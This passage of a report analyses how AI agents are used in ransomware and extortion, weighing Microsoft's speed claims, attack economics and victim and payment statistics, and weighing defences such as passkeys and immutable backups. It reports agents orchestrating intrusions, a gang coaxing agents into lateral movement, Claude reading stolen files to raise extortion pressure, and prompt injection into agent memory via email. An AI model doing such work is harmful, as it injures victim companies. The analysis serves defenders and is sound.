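Microsoft's researchers also write that "none of these represent new attack methods", and that the problem for defenders is the increase in scale and speed. Similarly, the red team says AI reduces the effort of finding and using routes that already exist. This still matters because that effort has protected many companies. Suppose the manufacturer's network contains a route from the sales laptop to the backups that would take a skilled person three days to find. Most affiliates would have given up after an afternoon and tried another company. If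 an agent can find the same route for the price of a lunch, the manufacturer loses that protection.

The red team's view also fits the cases better than the idea of a new kind of threat, because a competent person with more time could have done what JADEPUFFER's agent did or found the secrets that s1ngularity collected. The view doesn't cover how many criminals have made the change, which Microsoft still puts at very few.

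### Claims and evidence by stage

| Stage | Microsoft's claim | Evidence | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and weaponisation | AI finds flaws, and often a good prompt is enough to weaponise them | Counts of published and exploited flaws, which don't record AI use; the red team's judgement | Choose which software to attack and get access to a capable model |
| Phishing | AI customises messages at scale | Telemetry on the share of incidents, but not on who wrote the messages | Choose the victims and use the stolen passwords |
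| Attacks on exposed systems | AI-orchestrated intrusions came in through known flaws | JADEPUFFER and related intrusions that Microsoft observed | Set the goal and supply the servers |
| Writing malware | Attackers frequently use AI to generate it | No figure in Coker's account; Anthropic documented one seller | Sell the program or deliver it to victims |
| Credential discovery | Days to minutes | Two real cases, s1ngularity and JADEPUFFER | Write and spread the malware, or launch the agent |
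| Lateral movement | Days to minutes | Laboratory tests; little from real extortion cases | Approve important steps, as in the espionage campaign |
| Exfiltration | Days to minutes | No measurement in Coker's account | Decide which data to take |
| Encryption or destruction | The first automated ransomware extortion attack has happened | One case, which Sysdig investigated | Choose the victim and make sure that decryption works |
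| Ransom demand and negotiation | None in the ten takeaways | JADEPUFFER's ransom note; no documented negotiation by an agent | Bargain with the victim and collect the money |

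## What automation does to the speed and scale of extortion

Microsoft's figures for the speed of attacks are hard to compare because each measures something different. To interpret a figure, we need to know when the timing starts and ends and which attacks are included.

### What each clock measures

Microsoft's claim that AI has cut post-compromise steps from days to minutes has the most bearing on ransomware, but it is also the vaguest. Coker's account doesn't specify whether the time is measured from the break-in or from the start of each step. An agent might search a server for passwords in five minutes but start two days after the break-in. Coker also gives no average or number of cases, so the claim could refer to a typical attack or the fastest one of the year. The closest documented example from an extortion case is JADEPUFFER's half-hour on the production database, but that was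 one server and the agent already had the password.

Microsoft's November summary gives a median of less than 24 hours from a flaw's "discovery in the wild" to weaponisation. The starting point is unclear, because security researchers usually say that a flaw is being exploited in the wild when criminals are already using it, which means it has already been weaponised. Microsoft may instead count from when anyone outside the software's maker notices the flaw. The median can only include flaws that somebody weaponised, and attackers never use most flaws. It suggests that a company may get very little warning of a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't mean that half of the 72,000 flaws expected in 2026 will be used in attacks within a day.

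Other companies have measured very different times. TechTarget's *News brief* cites the security company Flashpoint, which found that the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to its use in attacks fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. The 2025 average is still more than forty times Microsoft's figure, but both could be right, because one slow case can raise an average far above the median. If attackers use nine flaws one day after disclosure and a tenth after 400 days, the median is one day and the average is about 41.

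CrowdStrike, another security company, measures from a later point, the publication of a working method of attack. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of publication. Once a method is published, other attackers only have to copy it.

None of these time measurements shows whether AI did the work. Flashpoint's average fell by 94% in five years, and language models were of little use for this kind of programming during the first part of that period.

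Microsoft reports a median of 5.3 hours between a container starting in the cloud and the first attempt to exploit it. This mostly measures how thoroughly people scan the internet, and criminals were running programs that try every reachable address long before they had AI agents. The figure also doesn't measure how quickly attackers break in, since most attempts fail against a container with up-to-date software. The report's web page describes what seems to be the same figure as the average time before attackers reached "exposed cloud workloads", so it is unclear whether the number is a median or an average.

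### Why a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

Many software flaws are missing checks. Suppose an invoice program sets aside room for a 100-character name but never checks the length, so a longer name overwrites something important. The maker adds a check that rejects long names and sends the new version to its customers. Criminals can compare the two versions, as Microsoft's red team warned, to find the new check and work out the flaw it fixes. They then look for customers still running the old version.

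Comparing a program before and after an update is laborious because the compiled program is in machine code, and one update may change it in thousands of places for reasons unrelated to the security fix. SecureWorld's *2026 Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report* says attackers already use generative AI to turn a patch into a working attack in hours, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

How much this matters depends on how quickly a company patches. TechTarget also cites research in which organisations delayed patching critical flaws for 165 days on average. For a company that slow, it makes no difference whether attackers need ten days or ten hours to exploit a flaw. Companies that patch within a week have the most to lose, because that used to be fast enough for most flaws.

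### Storm-1175 as a measure of human speed

Microsoft's other figure is the only one that measures the length of a whole ransomware attack. Storm-1175, the group that installs Medusa ransomware, has done so as little as 24 hours after breaking in. Microsoft's November summary lists this under the heading "Time has collapsed", next to a remark about the AI era, so a reader could easily take it for an example of what AI does.

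Microsoft's detailed account of Storm-1175's attacks, *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026), attributes the group's speed to its consistent use of recently disclosed flaws, and mentions AI only when recommending Microsoft's own security products. Somebody in the group may well use a chatbot, but Storm-1175 is still the best available measure of what skilled people achieve without an agent running the attack.

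The 24 hours is also the group's best time. Many of its attacks took five to six days.

Storm-1175 has exploited more than 16 flaws since 2023, most of them after the software's maker had disclosed them. The group was using one flaw on 25 April 2025, the day after the maker disclosed it. It has also used at least three flaws before anyone disclosed them, two of them a week before. Microsoft suggests the group has become better at developing attacks or has found someone to buy them from.

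After getting in, the group relies heavily on ordinary software. It creates an administrator account and moves around the network with remote-control tools that IT departments routinely use. A file-synchronisation program copies the data out and can keep uploading new and changed files unattended. A tool for installing programs on many computers at once then distributes the ransomware. Conventional software had therefore already automated much of the copying and nearly all of the spreading. The work left to people is mostly judgement, such as deciding where to go next and which account to steal, so an AI agent would have to save time there.

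The cases so far don't show that agents are faster, because none includes a time for an AI-orchestrated attack on a whole company's network. JADEPUFFER wrecked a single server, and Storm-3168, if it used an agent at all, started with stolen identities and still took about 18 hours.

Storm-1175's later history also suggests that something other than speed limits the number of its victims. On 2 August 2026 Microsoft saw the group using its own ransomware instead of Medusa, according to the independent blogger cyberwarrior76 in *Modus Operandi*. This was the first activity Microsoft had observed from the group since April. The group can finish an attack in a day, but it apparently went at least three months without one, though Microsoft may have missed some attacks or the group may have been busy writing its new program. Its new ransom note gives victims three days to make contact, three times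 as long as its fastest attack took.

### Speeding up one stage

A faster agent may do little to speed up the whole attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an affiliate attacking the manufacturer from the earlier example needs 2 hours to get in, 16 to find the important systems and their credentials, 5 to copy the data and 1 to encrypt it. An agent then makes the discovery stage 32 times faster.

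| Stage (invented numbers) | Person | Agent does the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Discovery | 16 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Theft | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Encryption | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Attack in total | 24 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Negotiation | 240 hours | 240 hours |
| From entry to payment | 264 hours | 248.5 hours |

The attack becomes less than three times faster, even though one stage is 32 times faster. Even an agent that did the discovery instantly would only cut the total to 8 hours. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. With ten days of negotiation included, the time from entry to payment shrinks by only about 6%.

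For the manufacturer, though, the difference between 24 hours and 8.5 could be decisive. If the affiliate gets in at 6 p.m., the faster attack is over by 2:30 a.m., while the slower one runs through the next working day, when somebody may notice a server behaving strangely.

The 6% also understates what the affiliate gains. Waiting for a reply takes no effort, and one person can negotiate with several victims at once, so a busy affiliate is limited by hours of work. An affiliate with 240 hours to spend on break-ins can carry out 10 attacks by doing every stage by hand. If the agent handles discovery without supervision, each attack takes 8 hours of the affiliate's time, and 240 hours are enough for 30. The affiliate's time limits the number of victims less as the agent takes over more stages, so speed may matter to criminals mainly because it lets them carry out more attacks.

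### More attempts, less income

More attacks don't necessarily bring in more money. Before costs, a criminal's expected income is

attempts × success rate × payment rate × average payment.

Suppose one affiliate chooses targets carefully and attacks 100 companies. Another sets an agent loose on 1,000. These numbers are invented too.

| | Careful affiliate | Careless automation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 1,000 |
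| Success rate | 5% | 2% |
| Victims | 5 | 20 |
| Payment rate | 25% | 5% |
| Expected number of payments | 1.25 | 1 |
| Average payment | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected income | $250,000 | $200,000 |

The careless affiliate harms four times as many companies but earns 20% less. The success rate falls because the agent attacks whatever it finds, including well-defended companies. The payment rate could fall because some victims can't afford the ransom, some have lost nothing they care about, and some learn that the criminal can't restore their files, as JADEPUFFER's operator probably couldn't. The average payment might well fall too, since smaller companies have less money.

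The AI Security Institute estimated that a full laboratory run with Claude Opus costs $85. At that rate, running the agent 1,000 times would cost up to $85,000, though many attempts would fail early and cost much less.

The result is sensitive to the payment rate. At 6.25% instead of 5%, the careless affiliate would earn as much as the careful one. If an agent could make 1,000 attempts as competently as the careful affiliate makes 100, expected income would be $2.5 million. Agents might also raise the payment rate by reading the stolen files and finding what would hurt the victim most, as Claude did in the August 2025 extortion case. So automation could make extortion much more profitable, but only if it doesn't lower the quality of the attacks.

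A criminal group called CL0P has shown how mass extortion can lose its value even without AI agents. CL0P buys details of an undisclosed flaw in widely used business software, steals data from as many of the software's users as possible before anyone notices, and extorts each of them separately, without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021. More than 100 organisations were affected, so CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Coveware negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, so it has a better view of payments than most.

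CL0P had named about 71 victims in its latest campaign by late September 2026, but the security company GuidePoint has not confirmed a single payment. Hinton reports that GuidePoint attributes this to the kind of data CL0P stole, mostly engineering files and product specifications. Losing those brings a company less pressure from regulators than losing customers' personal details. ShinyHunters, which also steals data without encrypting it, has averaged about $600,000 per victim in the payments GuidePoint traced to it in 2026.

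Hinton describes a campaign, studied by the security company GreyNoise, in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against servers running PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. The agents compromised at least 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 395 in all, across 48 countries. An ordinary script can also attack many servers at once when they share a flaw, so the speed is less impressive than it sounds. Hinton mentions no ransom demands, so the campaign is evidence about the attempts and successes in the formula but not the payment rate.

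### Record numbers of victims

Firms that track extortion mostly count the victims that criminals name on leak sites. By that measure, the third quarter of 2026 was the worst on record. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 2,830 victims from the security company Check Point, and Hinton gives GuidePoint's figure of 2,760. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks, counted by the consumer research firm Comparitech. GuidePoint's figure is up 21% on the previous quarter and 75% on a year earlier, which implies about 1,580 victims in the third quarter of 2025.

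The three totals agree fairly well, but the firms read the same leak sites, so they share the same errors. Nobody has confirmed that all the listed organisations were attacked. Some of the attacks are also old. The group DeadLock published most of its victims in one batch in July, and Check Point thinks these were earlier cases that DeadLock had never listed. Although the firms describe the attacks as ransomware, many of the listed victims had data stolen but not encrypted.

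Leak sites also leave out many of the victims who pay, so a fall in payments can look like a rise in attacks. In GuidePoint's own negotiations, the share of clients who paid dropped from 50% to just under 21% in a year. If that held for all victims, and criminals listed everyone who refused and nobody who paid, the number of listed victims would rise by nearly 60% with no increase in attacks. The real effect is probably much smaller, because GuidePoint's percentages come from only 18 cases in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and it says its cases skew towards severe attacks. But some of the record may consist of companies that would once have paid to stay off the list.

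### Payments

Victims seem to be refusing to pay more often. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter ended without a payment. The payment rate rose slightly from the previous quarter but stayed near its historic low.

Ransomware payments to all criminal groups totaled about $820 million in 2025, the latest year with full figures. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites this total from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Payments were 8% lower than in 2024, although claimed attacks had risen by about half, so criminals earned roughly 40% less per claimed attack.

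| Source | Cases | Share that paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% | Median $400,000, average $1,025,278 |
| GuidePoint, cited by Hinton | 29 negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
| Sophos | Survey of 2,158 victims, 2026 | 48% of those whose data was encrypted | Median $769,000 |
| Chainalysis, cited by Trent | Cryptocurrency payments, 2025 | About 28% | Total of about $820 million |

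Sophos's higher figure of 48% covers only victims whose data the attackers encrypted, which happened in 56% of attacks. So about 27% of all the attacks led to a payment after encryption, which is close to the Chainalysis figure. Some other victims may have paid to keep stolen data private.

The amounts paid are much less consistent. Coveware's median payment rose by 167% in a quarter while its average fell by 45%. Coveware thinks criminals are demanding more from mid-sized companies while large ones refuse to pay millions when their systems still work. That may be right, but only about a fifth of victims pay, so a few unusual cases can change both numbers a lot. GuidePoint's average payment rose by 34% in a year, but the total its clients paid fell from $2.2 million to about $1.9 million because about six of them paid instead of nine.

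Careless automation would produce more victims and slightly less income, but there are other explanations for this pattern. In Sophos's survey, 66% of victims with encrypted data restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year. Victims of data theft have also had reason to doubt that paying keeps the theft secret. Leaked internal chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases quiet.

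### Whether AI caused the rise

The number of victims was growing quickly before the first documented case of agentic ransomware. Claimed attacks rose by about half in 2025, when at most one case of AI-orchestrated extortion was publicly known. GuidePoint's count for the third quarter of 2026 was about 1,180 higher than a year earlier, and the known extortion cases involving agents would account for a tiny part of that increase.

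Sergey Shykevich, who directs threat intelligence at Check Point, gives a simpler explanation. The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in a quarter, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. The ten most active groups accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. AI might have helped some of the newcomers, as it helped the British ransomware seller who couldn't program. But affiliates also move between groups. After police disrupted LockBit in 2024, many affiliates of the group, which was once among the largest, joined rivals and seem not to have come back. Coveware also tracks criminals who work without a group, whom an AI agent might help most. They accounted for 6% of its cases, the same share as the largest group, but they had ranked just as high in the previous quarter.

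Some of the quarter's busiest campaigns depended on human labor. Coveware warns law firms about criminals who study senior partners' online profiles, then email and call them. These groups have mostly given up encryption, which saves them a great deal of work without AI. GuidePoint traces part of the increase in attacks on finance to a similar campaign against private equity firms. AI could be writing the emails or even preparing the calls, but neither Coveware's nor GuidePoint's figures show it.

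GuidePoint comes closest to connecting AI with the number of victims. It says agents now carry out parts of intrusions, and expects more attacks on organisations that used to be too small or obscure to be worth a criminal's time. This makes sense if agents reduce the work each attempt takes, and small companies are already worse at defending themselves. In Sophos's survey, 34% of those with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. But GuidePoint's expectation is still a forecast. If agents were already driving the rise in victims, the typical victim should be getting smaller, and the jump in Coveware's median payment does not suggest that.

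The security company Emsisoft is more sceptical. In *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, Connolly (2026) notes that Iran and Russia have attacked data centres with physical weapons, and suggests they might have used AI instead if it worked well enough. This is weak evidence about extortion, because a state at war may want to destroy a building permanently, while a ransomware affiliate needs only one badly defended company out of many.

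Microsoft's observation that AI-orchestrated attacks remain few is better evidence, though agents can be mistaken for people. AI assistance is even harder to rule out, because a leak site lists the victim and the group but doesn't show who wrote the phishing email. A single campaign could also change the numbers quickly. If the PaperCut attacker had extorted all 395 organisations and listed them on a leak site, they would have made up about 14% of the victims in GuidePoint's record quarter.

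Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks began in September, the last month of that quarter. Check Point counted 824 victims in September, the fewest of the three months, compared with 1,042 in August. Criminals often take days or weeks to list a victim, so any effect would show up mainly in the figures for October to December.

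## Defences against automated extortion, October to December 2026

Most of Microsoft's advice on AI-driven attacks would be just as useful against human attackers. Geller reports that the advice centres on identity and data governance, which means controlling who and what can sign in and which data they can reach. In its ten takeaways, Microsoft calls phishing-resistant sign-in, well-kept accounts and strict control of administrator rights "the best safeguards against cyber attacks". If AI speeds up attackers without giving them new methods, the old defences should still work. But companies often apply them only partly, which is riskier when the attacker is an AI agent.

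### Why half-measures protect less

Suppose an attacker inside the manufacturer's network tries one route after another, such as an old password, a shared folder or an account nobody deleted. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In this invented example, a person gives up after 10 attempts and an agent after 200.

| Chance that one attempt works | Person, 10 attempts | Agent, 200 attempts |
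|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% |

Fixing half the weaknesses nearly halves the risk from the person but barely reduces the risk from the agent. The manufacturer would have to fix about 95% of them to bring the risk from the agent down to 18%. The table exaggerates somewhat because it treats the attempts as independent. In a real network, if one attempt fails, similar attempts will probably fail too.

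Dustin Bolander, who runs CyberDrain, which makes management software for Microsoft 365, sees the same change among IT providers. In Burke's *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (2026), he says providers could once make some mistakes and get by on luck, but the speed of agents has removed "any margin of error" for those who are weak on the basics.

### Sign-ins and administrator rights

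A passkey replaces the password with a secret key kept on the employee's devices. The device uses the key to answer a challenge from the genuine website, and won't answer one from a site with a different address. A fake sign-in page therefore collects nothing useful, however convincing the AI-written email was.

A company that adopts passkeys has to enrol everybody, replace lost devices and find another solution for old programs that accept only passwords. In Sophos's survey, 47% of ransomware cases began with phishing or compromised credentials, which passkeys address directly. Passkeys don't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in a server. Malware on an employee's laptop can also steal the digital token that keeps the employee signed in, and a caller may persuade the help desk to register a new device.

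Reducing standing access limits what an attacker can do after getting in. Administrators can request extra rights for an hour when they need them, instead of holding them permanently. Microsoft also recommends tiered administration, in which the accounts that control the most important servers never sign in on ordinary computers. An agent searching a sales laptop then can't find those credentials.

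Requiring a second person to approve temporary administrator rights takes time, even in an emergency. If the production line stops at 3 a.m., an engineer may have to wake somebody to approve access. A company with one IT person can hardly divide the work. An attacker can also wait until an administrator has the rights, or rely on a tired approver who approves every request.

### Programs with too much access

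Two sets of attacks that Microsoft described in the autumn exploited the access that companies give to programs, which can't use a passkey on somebody's phone. Both involved ARTEX, the AI framework for security testing. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which summarises research by the cloud security company Wiz. A person gives ARTEX a target and an objective. One agent plans the next step, others carry it out with ordinary hacking tools, and their findings go into a shared map.

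On 21 October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, for an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software that IT providers use to look after their customers' systems. Customers had given its Cloud Backup service access to their Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace data so that it could protect it. As Greig (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, the attackers stole Cloud Backup credentials and used the service's existing access to enter customers' systems, so they did not need to trick any customer with a phishing email.

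ARTEX sped up this use of the stolen credentials. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying the group could "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". "Reach" is ambiguous, but Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes the 2,250 as organisations where the agents attempted to sign in, so the figure shouldn't be read as a count of victims. Microsoft says most of the group's targeting failed, but that in multiple cases the attackers gained privileged access in under three hours.

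How much of the attack people carried out is less clear. Microsoft says ARTEX can run a test from reconnaissance to exfiltration with little human interaction, but that describes what the tool can do, not how it was used here. The security company Huntress, which had its own records of the attack, describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator" in *AI, Scripts, Operator* and considers this consistent with Microsoft's account. A script alone can produce a high rate of sign-ins, so the agents probably contributed by choosing targets and deciding what to do after getting in.

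Neither this attack nor the ones that Microsoft described on 5 November should be called ransomware. Storm-0940 usually steals data, and Greig reports no ransom demand. In the November attacks, agents used application secrets that ARTEX had found on GitHub. In its summary, Microsoft doesn't say how many organisations were affected or mention extortion. An extortionist could use the same access, though, and a backup service's credentials would be especially valuable because they lead to the data whose loss would harm the victim most.

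A company can reduce this risk by giving programs credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically, so that one left on GitHub soon stops working. It can also limit each program's permissions to what it needs. The manufacturer's test program, for example, needs to delete test systems but not customer records. Microsoft adds that each AI agent a company uses should have its own identity and a named person responsible for it.

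The company first has to find all these programs, including those written by people who have left, and some will break when their credentials change. Even then, it depends on its suppliers. ConnectWise's customers couldn't protect ConnectWise's credentials. They could have restricted the backup service's permissions, but it needed to read their data to back it up.

### Patching the right machines quickly

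Microsoft puts speed first because, it argues, a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. It also wants security teams to measure how much exposure they have removed, and how quickly, instead of how many patches they have installed. If the manufacturer patches 299 of its 300 machines, or 99.7%, an agent can still get in if the last one is a server facing the internet.

If the Langflow server had been a real company's machine, quick patching would have stopped JADEPUFFER's agent there, but it wouldn't have kept the agent from logging in to the production database with a password it already had. Patching also can't fix a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

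Updates sometimes break things, so companies test them first, and a factory may have to stop a machine to install one. The work is also likely to increase, because Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it falls. A company that can't keep up should start with internet-facing systems and the flaws on CISA's list, and can take a vulnerable server offline until the update is ready.

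### Backups that an intruder can't delete

Microsoft's ten takeaways make resilience a core aim but don't mention backups, which do more than any other defence to weaken a ransomware demand. Backups matter even more if criminals hand the attack to AI agents that lose the decryption key, as JADEPUFFER's did.

In the cloud, a deletion lock prevents anyone from deleting something until the lock is removed. Storm-0501 removed many of these protections, and Storm-3168 targeted them too. If the stolen identity can remove the lock, an agent needs only one more request to do so. A fixed retention period is stronger, because even an administrator can't delete the backup before the period ends. A backup under a separate account whose credentials appear nowhere on the main network gives much of the protection of an offline copy.

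The company pays for storage throughout the retention period, even if someone backed up the wrong files. It may also have trouble complying when a customer has a legal right to have personal data erased. Restoring data is slow. Copying back 50 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than four and a half days at full speed, even if the attack took half an hour.

Even after the company has restored every file, the affiliate can still threaten to publish what they copied.

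### Noise, errors and false alarms

Making many attempts can help the defender as well as the agent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% over 10 attempts and 87% over 200.

Storm-0940's campaign was noisy. Greig reports more than 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October alone, and more than 1,000 failures at each of 48 accounts. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in lockouts, in which a system refuses further attempts after too many wrong passwords. At 2,900 attempts a minute, 111,000 would take 38 minutes, so the attackers can't have kept up that pace all day.

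A thousand failed sign-ins on one account should be easy to notice, but the attackers also spread some of their guesses thinly across many accounts, which is much harder to spot. A sign-in with a stolen application credential may produce no failure and can look like normal activity by the backup service. Failed sign-ins are therefore most useful for detecting attackers who are still guessing.

Defenders can also plant a decoy password that no employee or program has a reason to use. Any attempt to use it is a strong sign of an intruder, and an agent that tries everything is likely to try the decoy. This is a simpler version of what Sysdig did with its server. An intruder's errors can also raise an alarm, as Storm-3168's repeated failures to delete databases could have. But broken company software produces the same kinds of errors, and better agents will make fewer of them.

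An alert is useful only if someone responds in time, and an analyst who gets to it an hour later may be too late. An agent working at JADEPUFFER's pace, cautiously estimated at one action every 18 seconds, takes 200 actions in that hour.

Automatic containment removes that wait by disabling an account or disconnecting a computer from the network as soon as the software suspects an attack. Microsoft's defences stopped an attack on a shipping company 68 seconds after encryption began, which is good evidence that this can work. But this is a single success chosen by the company that sells the product, and it dates from February 2025, before the documented AI-orchestrated attacks.

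The danger is that the software will isolate computers by mistake. Suppose it does so once in every 10,000 days of a computer's use. With 300 computers, the manufacturer would have about 11 false alarms a year. If a real attack came once every five years, there would be about 55 wrong isolations for each right one. This could still be acceptable if each mistake left somebody without a laptop for an hour, but it would do serious harm if the software isolated the server that runs the production line, because stopping production is what a ransomware affiliate threatens to do.

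An attacker could even cause such a stoppage deliberately. Account lockouts, a simple form of automatic containment, seem to have blocked most of Storm-0940's password guesses. They can also shut out the accounts' owners, though some systems still admit people signing in from a familiar place. A sensible compromise is to let software isolate laptops by itself but have it ask a person before acting on critical servers. But attackers want those servers most, so the response would be slowest where the damage would be greatest.

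### Do defenders need AI of their own?

In the opening statement of Microsoft's report, Cox and Yeh write that the capabilities speeding up attackers can let defenders "operate more continuously and at machine speed". The reasoning is that people can't read all the signals from email, sign-ins and cloud services fast enough to stop an attack that takes minutes.

Ordinary software can disconnect a laptop in a second once somebody has decided that it is under attack. AI could save more time in reaching that decision, by working out that a strange email, a new sign-in and a burst of file copying belong to the same attack. This is plausible because models are good at summarising large amounts of text. But neither the opening statement nor the ten takeaways compares response times with and without AI, so they don't show how much faster AI makes defenders.

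The workload does seem to be a real problem. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reported on 2 December that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks think security teams will need structural changes to cope with it. Palo Alto Networks, like Microsoft, sells tools for this work.

Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable agent more easily than defenders can. An affiliate whose agent fails at nine companies can still extort the tenth, but a security agent that wrongly shuts down one company in ten would soon be taken out of use. A security agent also needs broad access, which makes its identity worth stealing, and it has to read material that attackers can write. Microsoft's red team warns that anyone who can insert text into what an agent reads can often get that text into the agent's memory, most often through email.

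JADEPUFFER relied on old flaws and default passwords, and Microsoft found that the related intrusions also exploited known flaws. A company with an unpatched server on the internet would gain more from an afternoon of updates than from a new AI product. For a firm like the manufacturer, updates seem the right priority.

The most convincing defensive use of AI may come before an attack, in finding forgotten servers, exposed secrets and accounts with too much access. Companies have known about patching for decades and still leave servers unpatched, partly because they don't know what they own. Microsoft says AI is already helping defenders find weaknesses faster. A mistake at that stage wastes an hour of somebody's time instead of stopping a factory, and defenders can search all week with full access to the network, which an intruder can't. ConnectWise's customers would have needed something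 more, because patching their own systems couldn't protect a supplier's credentials.

### New extortion cases and official warnings

In two ransomware cases that came to light in November, AI agents did work that Microsoft's report had documented mainly in laboratories and espionage. In the first, the group behind Aur0ra ransomware gave agents stolen credentials and let them move through victims' networks towards domain administrator access, which typically gives control of most of a company's Windows computers. Markovic (2026) reported the case in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*.

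This is more direct evidence of automated lateral movement in extortion than JADEPUFFER, whose agent moved only within Sysdig's decoy. People still supplied the credentials, so the attack was only partly automated. Passkeys might have made some of the stolen credentials useless, and tiered administration would have given the agents fewer places to find more privileged ones.

The other case is the 3AM ransomware attack that Bitdefender investigated. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) dates the attack to September and reports that the attackers took financial data from a group of British schools. Baciu calls this mix of human and agent work a hybrid operation, which is probably more accurate than calling it either AI-assisted or AI-orchestrated.

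In October, CBS News published a much larger claim under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked" could cover anything from an AI agent running the whole attack to a criminal using AI to correct the spelling in a phishing email. The figure is therefore compatible with Microsoft's observation that AI-orchestrated attacks are still few, and it is weak evidence of how many attacks are automated.

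Britain gave the clearest warning of any government, but the "marked rise" that its National Cyber Security Centre reported covers more than extortion. China's foreign ministry denied knowing about the ARTEX attacks, which by October included intrusions at South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and stopped publishing its code on 8 October. By then other people had copied it more than 12,000 times on GitHub, so criminals can keep using and changing it without the developer's help.
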